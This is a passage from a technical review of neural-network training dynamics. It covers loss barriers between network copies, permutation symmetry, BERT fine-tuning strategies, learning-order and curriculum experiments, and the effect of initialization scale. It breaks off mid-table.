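Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the trend. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run from every branching point and reset the learning rate schedule to its beginning. The barriers were the same as before. In Pawlak's experiments, a similar reset removed most of the harm from early blur. Both results can hold because the barrier compares the copies with each other, not with the network they came from, and a high learning rate could carry both copies away from the original region together. The experiment shows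 that ordinary training noise stops affecting the choice of basin, but a change in the data could still affect it.

### What else happens in the first few epochs?

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the branching experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In a ResNet20, the barrier fell to about zero for copies made after two or three epochs, even with a constant learning rate. Finished copies in different basins gave different labels to the same test image more often than copies in the same basin did. Copies in the same basin still disagreed on some images, though less often the later they had branched, so two networks can share a basin without computing the same function.

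Fort and colleagues also measured the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a gradient step on one image changes the network's output on another. The kernel stays fixed in the lazy regime, so a changing kernel is a sign that the network is learning features. It changed fastest during the same two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. They also froze the kernel at different times and continued training. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error that the initial kernel gave. But to match ordinary training, the kernel had to come from somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90 of 200. These networks therefore kept learning useful features long after they had settled into a basin.

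This timing also suggests that critical periods don't end because a network settles into a basin. These networks settled by epoch 3, whereas blur in Achille and colleagues' main experiment did the most harm when it began around epoch 30. The comparison is rough because the networks and training recipes were different.

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) followed a ResNet-20 through its first ten epochs on CIFAR-10. For about the first ten steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. Accuracy and the size of the weights then rose quickly until about step 500, after which all the changes slowed. Accuracy was 55% after one epoch (400 steps), close to 80% by step 2,000, and 91.5% at the end of training. Step 2,000 is also when ResNet-20 became stable in the branching experiment. So the network settles early by step count,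 but by then it already classifies most images correctly.

They also tested which parts of the data this phase depends on. They removed the smallest weights from a trained network, reset the rest to their values at an early step, and retrained the remaining subnetwork. With about 17% of the weights left, the subnetwork could match the full network only if those values came from step 500 or later. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the sparsest subnetworks of this kind reach full accuracy only under the condition that also makes two copies land in the same basin.

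Forty epochs of training to predict each image's rotation, without class labels, worked about as well as those first 500 steps, and so did 40 epochs on blurred images with the correct labels. Training on random labels gave no benefit in the first ten epochs and did harm after that. Much of what a network learns in this phase therefore seems to concern images in general, and labels make the learning faster. This is some reason to doubt that the early phase mainly selects between features that predict the label, although the test measured how well pruned networks train, not which features they use.

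### Changing a single weight

In the branching experiments, the copies received different noise at every step after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this noise by giving both copies the same batches in the same order with the same augmentations, on hardware set to do its arithmetic identically each time. Two untouched copies then finished with identical weights. The experimenters changed one copy once, at a chosen step, and measured the barrier between the copies at the end of training. The change was either an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen size, or random noise added to the weights.

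The main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial size produced a large barrier. Applying this change to only one of the roughly one million weights also produced a barrier. Ordinary hardware introduces much more variation than that, so two runs with the same seed can end up in different basins unless the hardware is also deterministic.

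The sensitivity fell quickly. After 0.5% of training (about 125 steps), the same changes led to much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale had any effect. Settling into a basin is therefore a matter of degree, and the stable point in Frankle and colleagues' experiment marks when ordinary training noise can no longer separate the copies. At the start, both kinds of change produced high barriers, but later the direction of the change mattered more. A network that is stable to training noise may therefore not be equally stable to other disturbances.

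Neither the barrier nor the distance between the copies' weights grew exponentially, so despite the paper's title, the copies did not behave like a textbook chaotic system.

Kwok and colleagues also looked for training recipes that make networks more stable. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2% (a longer warm-up) helped. Of the single changes they tried, replacing the network's 20 layers with 8 wider ones improved stability the most, but the comparison can't show whether width or depth mattered because both changed. Combining the wider, shallower network with the longer warm-up worked better than either alone, but changes at the very start of training still produced barriers. The Adam optimizer made training less stable. The paper's main text and appendix report opposite effects for batch size and weight decay, so the paper doesn't establish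 the effect of either.

### Does pretraining settle the basin in advance?

In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues found that image networks fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) from the same pretrained network usually end up in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues found similar results when they pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for a long time and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1% of the initial scale produced no measurable barrier.

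Results for language models were less consistent. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. They found the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. The tendency may not be specific to language, since an image model given an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times larger than a version without it.

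Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its pretraining data and make it brittle. If so, a more brittle model can still be more accurate. On one of the two tasks, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the most pretrained checkpoint reached 91% on test data after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the least pretrained. Whether or not this explanation is right, more training doesn't always settle a network more firmly in one basin, at least when the task changes.

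### Two networks can be the same apart from the order of their neurons

Two networks can compute the same function in the same way and still have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with a single number x as input and two hidden ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Swapping the two units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but leaves the output the same for every x. Halfway between these two networks, both input weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x, which makes the barrier high.

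Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its function. This property is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of n units has n! possible orderings (3.6 million for ten units). In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proposed that loss barriers between networks trained with SGD generally disappear once their units are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues developed algorithms to find a good match, and both groups reported supporting evidence from image classification.

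Kwok and colleagues applied such an algorithm to their ResNet-20 copies, and the barriers did not fall at all. The algorithm may have missed an ordering that would work, but the researchers point out that the same method does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights, so it would be odd for it to fail completely on copies with a common start. They also compared the activity of the copies' last hidden layers with a measure that ignores the order of the neurons, and found that pairs with higher barriers between them had less similar activity. Averaging the predictions of two ResNet copies helped more when their activity was less similar, presumably because the copies made different mistakes. The copies therefore seem to compute different functions.

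Networks that make different mistakes on individual pictures may still rely on the same feature. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks from ten random starts, and all of them relied mainly on colour. These networks almost certainly ended in separate basins, at least before any reordering of neurons, because even copies that start from identical weights usually do. Separate basins can therefore contain networks that use the same feature.

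### Fine-tuned language models with different strategies

In some language tasks, such as natural language inference, the basins correspond to different strategies. In this task, a network takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The nurse called the driver" implies "The driver was called by the nurse" but not "The driver called the nurse". A network could do fairly well on ordinary examples by answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words, but it would get the last pair wrong.

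McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The runs used the same pretrained weights and data and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary held-out examples was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run, but accuracy on pairs that swap the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

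In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss barriers between these same networks. They compared the five networks that scored best and the five that scored worst on sentence pairs designed to catch word matching. Barriers were low within each group and higher between the groups, even though the researchers measured loss on ordinary MNLI examples.

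Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the networks by a stricter version of the barrier, the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two networks, and found two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster used sentence structure but had a different shortcut, classifying any complete phrase or clause within the first sentence as following from it. Cluster membership predicted a network's reliance on word matching much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. The researchers found similar clusters in networks fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions, where the clusters differed in how they handled changes in word order.

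Differences in neuron order probably don't explain these clusters, because an alignment algorithm showed that the neurons were already in matching order. Longer training didn't bring the runs together either. In the duplicate-question task, networks near the middle of a cluster moved further into it with more training, while some word-matching networks near the boundary drifted toward the other cluster.

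The link between basin and strategy is imperfect. Networks near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. The two MNLI clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the strategies may not have fitted the data equally well. In another task that involved judging whether sentences are grammatical, networks outside the main cluster were extremely rare.

Word matching is the simpler strategy by most measures, since it ignores word order, yet most of the MNLI runs ended in the cluster that uses sentence structure. Pretraining probably made sentence structure easy for BERT to extract, so the two strategies may have been similarly available even though one is more complex.

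### Networks trained with and without a cue

The language experiments left each network's strategy to chance. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled it by adding a cue to the training images. In one dataset, each CIFAR-10 picture had a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position indicated the class. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, while networks trained without it relied on the picture. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture, leaves both networks' performance unaffected.

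A ResNet-18 trained with the box and one trained without it had a loss barrier on the straight line between them, and aligning their neurons did not remove it. A simple curved path of low loss did join them. From such results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons. They show this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

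They don't claim the converse, that networks with different mechanisms must have a barrier between them. In a linear model, the average of two perfect solutions is also perfect, whichever features they use, so there is no barrier. They suggest that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected when the mechanisms are about equally complex. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same feature, especially if the possible features are similarly simple.

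Their conjecture also implies that if no reordering of neurons can remove the barriers between the copies of Kwok and colleagues' ResNets, then changing one weight at the start must have changed which image properties the network uses. The copies' different activity is consistent with this, but nobody tested them on images with conflicting cues.

Lubana and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean data makes a network stop using a cue. They trained networks on datasets in which 60% to 90% of images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks whose original training data had the box in 80% of images. A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% (chance) in the last.

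| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the networks did well on clean images, but their predictions still depended on the box whenever it was present. Retraining the last layer did not remove this dependence either. The clean images did not contain the box, so relying on it caused no errors for training to correct.

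In a related experiment, networks fine-tuned for 100 epochs with a small or medium learning rate generally remained linearly connected to the original network and continued to use the cue. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and those networks ignored the cue. A small learning rate had the same effect when every original training image had contained the box, because those networks had learned nothing useful about the pictures and needed new features to classify the clean images.

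The connectivity-based method in the last row of the table adds two terms to the loss. The first creates a barrier between the new network and the old one. The second makes the average internal activity for each class the same with and without the box. Both turned out to be important, the first for pushing the network toward a different mechanism and the second for helping determine which one. The second term requires images with the box as well as clean ones, so the method works only when the experimenter knows which cue to remove.

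### Basins and the three hypotheses

Kwok and colleagues' single-weight experiment shows that chance can decide which basin a network ends up in. It would also support the chance version of (c) for features if networks in different basins used different features, but this doesn't seem to be true for colour and shape. The early choice of a basin is not evidence against hypothesis (a), which only requires that the basins training usually reaches contain networks that use the simple feature.

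The BERT experiments are better evidence for (c), because there the seed changed both the basin and the strategy. They fit the two-weight example with equally easy features, where a small initial difference lasts. They also count against (a) as an account of fine-tuning, because the simpler strategy did not win in most runs and longer training did not make all the runs converge on one strategy. A defender of (a) could reply that fine-tuning is short, or that pretraining had changed which strategy was simpler for the network.

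None of these experiments separates (a) from (b). Lubana and colleagues' networks kept using the cue they had learned first, as (b) predicts, but that cue was also the simplest feature, so (a) predicts the same result.

A branching experiment could show whether a network settles on a feature at the same time as it settles into a basin. The experimenter would copy a network at different training steps, finish training the copies on different data orders, and test which feature each copy uses. The two features would need to be about equally easy to learn, or a first phase of training would need to give the harder one a head start. Without that head start, copies trained on the matched images of the running case would probably all classify a red triangle by colour, whichever basin they were in.

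## What happens when the order of learning is changed?

The reversed-order test, in which a network learns the complex feature first, is the most direct way to distinguish (a) from (b). The simple feature should then take over if (a) is right, and the complex one should stay if (b) is right. Scimeca and colleagues' shape-first networks support (b) only weakly, because those networks had almost no error left to learn from. Other researchers have changed the order by training on one feature before another, changing the learning rate, applying a penalty for a short time, or sorting the training examples.

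### Teaching the hard feature first

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer fully connected networks on lists of 32 yes-or-no inputs. Each network had two outputs. The first had to report the value of a single input, which is an easy, linear feature. The second had to report whether the sum of four other inputs, W, X, Y and Z, was odd:

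hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

This is hard to learn because flipping any one of the four inputs flips the answer, so no input helps predict it without the other three. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

Because each feature had its own output, the networks had to learn both, and they ended up getting both right on new inputs. The experiment therefore can't show which feature wins when the two compete to predict one label. It shows how strongly a network represents each feature, which Lampinen and colleagues measured in the last hidden layer as the share of variance that the feature explains:

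R² = 1 − (variance left over after predicting the layer's activity from the feature) / (total variance)

*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that when the networks learned both features together, the easy one explained over half of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard one.

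Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by training networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then adding the easy one. Over ten seeds, this narrowed the gap between the features, but the easy one still explained more of the variance. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Taken at face value, these results mean that learning order explains part of the easy feature's advantage, and something about simplicity explains the rest.

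The reversal was probably incomplete, though, because even networks that had to learn the hard feature first already represented the easy one before training. A linear decoder could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

### Why does a gap remain?

The measure also understates how much of a network's activity goes into computing the hard feature. XOR is a smaller case that shows why. It is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network could compute it with one hidden unit for "X or Y" and another for "X and Y", or with one for "X and not Y" and another for "Y and not X".

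| X | Y | XOR | X or Y | X and Y | X and not Y | Y and not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of units exist only to compute XOR, but if all four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains a third of the variance in either pair. The first pair also distinguishes 00 from 11, and the second distinguishes 01 from 10, although XOR has the same value for both inputs in each case. A linear feature needs only a unit that copies the input, and the feature explains all of that unit's variance.

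Lampinen and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the variance explained by all 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z. A large gap remained when the networks learned both features together, but it vanished when they learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance. The 2025 paper gives the same two causes. Networks are biased towards the features they learn first, and a nonlinear feature has several non-equivalent codes, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

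With the correction, the easy feature has a large advantage only if the network learns it first. That supports (b), but it concerns how strongly a feature is represented, not which of two features the network uses. Lampinen and colleagues also found that features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, and they suggest that networks learn common features earlier. This is weaker evidence about order because a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 when it is present in 10% of examples and 0.25 when it is present in 50%. The rarer feature would therefore explain less variance even if the network encoded both in the same way.

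The feature a network learns first isn't always the one it represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture. All learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Convolutional networks without skip connections (links that let a signal bypass some layers) represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have them, represented shape most strongly. When the images contained three objects and each label had only two values, the ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the fully connected networks, the easy feature was also no longer the more strongly represented one at the end of training under certain combinations of optimizer and dropout, a method that switches off random units during training.

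How strongly a network represents a feature affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of trained networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the original network had learned both. An early advantage could therefore grow from one stage of training to the next.

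### Changing the order with the learning rate

An experimenter can also change the order of learning without changing the data. Image networks usually generalize best when training starts with a high learning rate and switches to a lower one later, although a low rate gives better results at first. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explain this by the order in which networks learn different patterns.

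The theoretical dataset contains two kinds of pattern. The first is linear, so a single threshold can classify it, but it is so noisy that a network needs many examples to learn it well. The second consists of three directions that lie very close together, with the middle one labeled positive and the outer two negative. Much like a three-slab feature, it requires a nonlinear function to fit, but a network needs only a few examples to generalize. A fifth of the examples contain only the linear pattern, a fifth contain only the nonlinear one, and three fifths contain both.

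With a high learning rate, the network first learns the linear pattern from the 80% of examples that contain it. It learns the nonlinear pattern only after the rate falls, because until then the updates are too noisy for it to separate the three close directions. With a low rate from the start, it learns the nonlinear pattern first. That pattern already accounts for the labels of the mixed examples, so the network learns the linear pattern only from the 20% of examples that contain nothing else. This is a quarter as many as with the high rate, and the network does worse on the linear pattern at test time.

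This is the reverse of the usual gradient starvation, because the nonlinear pattern holds back the linear one. Both networks reach a low training loss, but they generalize differently because they learned the patterns in a different order. Li and colleagues point out that this requires a loss with more than one minimum. A strongly convex problem has only one, so training reaches the same solution whatever route it takes, as in the lazy-regime theorem about gradient starvation.

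The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained and every step includes artificial noise. Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch to the images that a network could memorize. With a low learning rate, the network learned the patch immediately and was less accurate on unmodified images. With a high rate, it did not learn the patch until the rate was lowered. A network could also start with a low rate and avoid this loss of accuracy if they added noise to its hidden units early in training and reduced it later, which suggests that the noise matters more than the size of the steps.

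Which pattern counts as simpler depends on the measure. The linear pattern is simpler by Shah and colleagues' measure, which counts the straight pieces in the decision boundary, but the nonlinear pattern is probably simpler by Marty and colleagues' measure, which depends on how many examples a network needs. The result is good evidence that order affects what a network learns, but it doesn't show a network learning a feature that is more complex under every definition in place of a simpler one. A defender of (a) could also say, as with optimizers, that each learning rate produces its own fixed bias toward certain solutions.

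### Interventions that last only a short time

Early interventions can also be very brief. The toy network that a commenter cited in the discussion of Hebbar and Hubinger's proposal was a fully connected ReLU network, 500 units wide, that learned to separate two classes of points. The commenter trained it with and without an L1 regularizer, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to zero, and got different boundaries between the classes. In a third run, the commenter applied the regularizer for only about the first 100 steps, and the resulting boundary persisted for at least 5,000 more steps without it.

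The commenter chose this case because the simple dataset, a network much larger than it needed to be, and exact gradients seemed to make path dependence least likely. But exact gradients may have helped the early boundary last, because they lack the noise of small random batches, which can move a network between solutions that fit equally well. The evidence is also only a few pictures of one toy network, so it shows that a short intervention can have a lasting effect but not how often this happens.

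Error alone is not always enough to undo what a network learned first. Liu and colleagues trained networks on random labels, then switched to the true labels. The networks had high error at the switch, but plain SGD still led them to a poor solution. Training with more regularization avoided it.

In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues suppressed a pattern that normally appears early in BERT's pretraining, when some of the model's attention heads (components that select which other words to use when processing a word) abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words. Suppressing this pattern prevented the model from developing its usual grammatical abilities, but suppressing it only briefly improved the model, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful ones. So delaying something that normally comes early can change the result in a language model too, although this experiment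 did not test a simple feature against a complex one that predicted the same labels.

### Rules before exceptions

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three training orders on a task that a simple rule almost solves. People and networks learned to classify eight cartoon bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the correct answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

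The 207 participants each completed five blocks of 48 trials. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of trials with exceptions rose steadily from 0% in the first block to 50% in the last. The complex-to-simple order ran the same blocks in reverse. With no curriculum, the share was 25% throughout, so everyone saw the same number of exceptions overall. For each participant, Rubruck and colleagues trained a small network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of trials. They inferred which strategy each learner was using at test.

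| Training order | People using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule and exceptions | People using the rule alone | Networks using the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

These differences could be due only to what the learners saw last, so Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra block in which 25% of trials were exceptions. The simple-to-complex networks' advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 4.0, and the complex-to-simple networks' disadvantage disappeared.

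The complex-to-simple order is quite close to the reversed-order test. By the last block, no exceptions remained, so the rule alone and the rule with exceptions fitted every trial equally well. If an early complex solution persisted, most learners who had found it should have kept it. But only 65.5% of people who used the rule and its exceptions in one block still did so in the next, compared with 94.8% in the simple-to-complex order. The share using the rule alone rose from 1.4% in the first block to 36.1% in the fourth, a drift toward the simpler strategy that (a) predicts.

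The comparison with (a) is limited because many of these learners may never have learned the exceptions properly. Rubruck and colleagues also added random noise to the networks' hidden units on every trial, partly to imitate noise in human brains and partly because earlier theory predicts curriculum effects in noisy networks. The noise leaves some error even on bugs that a network has learned, so the network's weights keep changing. In the two-weight example, a penalty on large weights had a similar effect and let the simple feature become dominant.

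### Can early learning make later features harder to find?

In the simple-to-complex order, learning the rule first helped networks learn the exceptions. This is compatible with (b), because gradient starvation needs an early feature that already gives the right answer, and the rule gives the wrong answer on exceptions. A network that uses only the rule therefore keeps making errors on them. Half of the trials in the last block were exceptions, so those errors had a large effect on training.

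Rubruck and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. While a network learns the rule, its hidden layer comes to represent the bugs mainly along one dimension. The dimensions needed for the exceptions then produce little activity and weak gradients, so the network has difficulty recovering them. They measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance of the hidden activity along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 2 if two directions share it equally. It averaged 2.37 after the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 without a curriculum. That is a small difference, but across all the networks the ratio had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the exceptions.

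In a second experiment, the networks learned one of two other rules before learning the rule with exceptions. One group started with a rule based on a single feature, which reduced their average participation ratio to 1.09. The other group started with an XOR rule based on two features and had an average ratio of 2.93. Without a simple-to-complex curriculum, the first group reached 70.8% accuracy on exceptions late in training and the second reached 73.8%. The curriculum raised test accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in the first group and 1.8 points in the second. In a matching experiment with 1,027 people, the curriculum also helped more after the one-feature rule than after the XOR rule.

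When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer and trained only the output layer, the type of pretraining no longer affected how much it helped. This fits their explanation, since a frozen hidden layer can't become compressed. But freezing wasn't the only difference between the two sets of networks, because the frozen ones also started with weights 100 times larger.

All of these networks were tiny and saw only eight different inputs. The advantage on exceptions appeared in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and noise, including at least four of the five without noise, so it doesn't seem to require added noise. However, it was measured at the end of training, when the simple-to-complex networks had just seen many exceptions.

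### Sorting examples by difficulty

On ordinary image datasets, networks learn examples in a very consistent order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts. After the first few epochs, either nearly all the networks classified a given image correctly or nearly all got it wrong. As training continued, images that nearly all the networks had got wrong became ones that nearly all got right. Scores for how early the networks learned each image had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50s, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much less accurate network.

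The order depended on both the data and the learner. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of neural networks. The shared order disappeared when networks learned random labels or learned to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds.

These results count against the chance version of (c) for natural images, at least if the order of examples reflects the order of features.

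In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) changed the order in which networks learned images by controlling which images they trained on first. They ranked each image by how consistently networks trained without it classified it correctly, then trained ResNet-50s on a growing share of the images. A curriculum started with the easiest images, an anti-curriculum started with the hardest, and a third version added images in random order. In one anti-curriculum, a network saw only the hardest fifth of the images for the first 80% of training. Networks trained this way learned hard images earlier than usual.

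When networks were trained for the usual length of time, the order of the images made no detectable difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules for adding images, each in all three orders. None was significantly better than standard training once they allowed for the number of schedules tried. They found the same on a larger set of food photographs. In total, they trained more than 25,000 networks.

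Easy-to-hard order did help when training was very short or when many labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, it made no difference over 17,600 steps, but it improved accuracy over 1,760 steps and helped even more over 352. With many wrong labels, some of the best schedules left out the mislabelled images, so the improvement came partly from cleaner data rather than from a better order. Starting with the hardest images didn't help in either situation.

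Wu and colleagues were looking for orders that improve accuracy, and they compared the best schedules of each kind. Their result shows that a network can start with hard images and still do as well as usual. It is weaker evidence that hard-first schedules never do the kind of harm that warm starts did in Ash and Adams's experiments.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones?

Training length explains some of the difference. Rubruck and colleagues' networks trained for only 240 steps, fewer than Wu and colleagues' shortest runs, in which order also mattered. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) supports this explanation with a mathematical model. When a network in the model learns from a stream of new examples, a curriculum speeds up learning but hardly changes final performance. The speedup also depends on the inputs containing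 many irrelevant details.

However, longer training doesn't always remove an effect of order. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the harm from training on random labels remained even after plain SGD had fit the true labels perfectly. The lasting effects in Li and colleagues' theory and in the L1 demonstration came from training with small steps or exact gradients. Early learning seems to have less influence when training keeps disturbing the weights through large steps, noise or a penalty. This is consistent with what happened to early blur when Pawlak reset the learning rate.

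Order also matters more when a feature learned early can predict the labels of later examples. In Li and colleagues' dataset, the nonlinear pattern predicts the label in every mixed example, so a network that has learned it gains little from also learning the linear one. Wu and colleagues sorted examples instead of features. A network that starts with unusual pictures of dogs still has to classify the ordinary ones, and the unusual pictures are unlikely to have taught it a complete alternative to the features it would normally learn. Their experiments therefore didn't set up the competition described in (b).

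Whether order appears to matter also depends on what is measured. Lampinen and colleagues' networks reached near-perfect accuracy in either order, and the difference appeared only in their hidden layers. Wu and colleagues measured only ordinary test accuracy. Their null result is strong evidence that order seldom changes test accuracy after full training on these datasets, but it provides little evidence about which features the networks used.

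## What removes the effects of early training?

Early training had lasting effects under some training recipes and almost none under others. For example, resetting the learning rate removed most of the harm from early training on blurred images. In one simple model, the starting point provably does not affect where training ends. That model shows how its influence can fade and how long this can take.

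### A model that always ends in the same place

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, which amounts to a single-layer network. The score for an input x is w·x, the weighted sum of its entries. With labels y of +1 and −1, the data are linearly separable if some w makes y(w·x) positive for every training example. When each example has more entries than there are examples, infinitely many directions of w can separate the data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that only some of them generalize well.

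Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent without a penalty turns the weights w toward the same direction from any starting point. This direction maximises the margin, which is the lowest score in favour of a correct label for weights of a fixed size. Morwani and colleagues' theorem has the same kind of end point.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weight vector w keeps growing, and the starting weights become a smaller and smaller part of it. The gradient also comes increasingly from the examples with the lowest scores, which determine the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how w therefore gets longer late in training while its direction slowly rotates.

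The rotation is extremely slow. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that with a fixed step size, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves the gap, and halving it again takes a trillion steps. If the steps are made larger as the gradient shrinks, the gap shrinks in proportion to log(t)/√t, so going from a thousand steps to a million cuts it about 16-fold. As in the two-weight example, training for a realistic time could therefore stop far short of the end point the theory predicts.

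### Starting scale in deeper networks

In networks with more than one layer, the size of the starting weights can change the solution. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows that large starting weights put such a network in the lazy regime and small ones put it in the rich regime, which affects how well it generalizes. The paper's exact analysis covers simple linear networks. An earlier version (Woodworth, Golan and colleagues, 2019) also demonstrates the change of regime in multilayer nonlinear networks.

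Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, use a network of this kind in which each input x_k has two weights, u_k and v_k. The score is

f = Σ (u_k² − v_k²) x_k

so u_k² − v_k² acts as a single effective weight on input k. In the lazy regime, training finds the largest margin for a given sum of squared effective weights. In the rich regime, it favours the largest margin for a given sum of their absolute values.

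Suppose every positive example is (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and every negative example is (-2, -1, -1, -1, -1). The lazy solution weights each input in proportion to its size, so the strongest input contributes half of the score. The rich solution puts all the weight on the strongest input. Each input alone predicts the label perfectly, so the starting scale alone can determine how many features a network uses.

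### Starting scale in image networks

Das and colleagues' experiment, cited earlier as evidence that an effect of initialization can last for thousands of epochs, measures how starting scale affects a much larger network. They trained 6,250 copies of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, covering 25 starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds. The learning rate started at 0.001 in every run and fell over 300 epochs. They evaluated each network at the epoch where its loss on separate validation images was lowest. For each combination of optimizer and batch size, they calculated initialization memory, the average test accuracy at the best starting scale minus the average at the worst.

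With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. This is the 26.5-point spread mentioned earlier, which was calculated before rounding. Training for 5,000 epochs left the spread almost unchanged, but those runs used only one seed per scale.

Under the same learning rate and number of epochs, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay, so weight decay can't explain its small spread. The final weights showed the same pattern. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights also finished with larger weights, but under the other three optimizers the final weights were similar in size.

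SGD can also erase the effect of starting scale if the rest of the recipe changes. The table gives the spread in test accuracy, in percentage points, for SGD with batches of 128. Seven of the nine figures come from a single seed.

| Initial learning rate | No penalty on weights | Penalty of 0.001 | Penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
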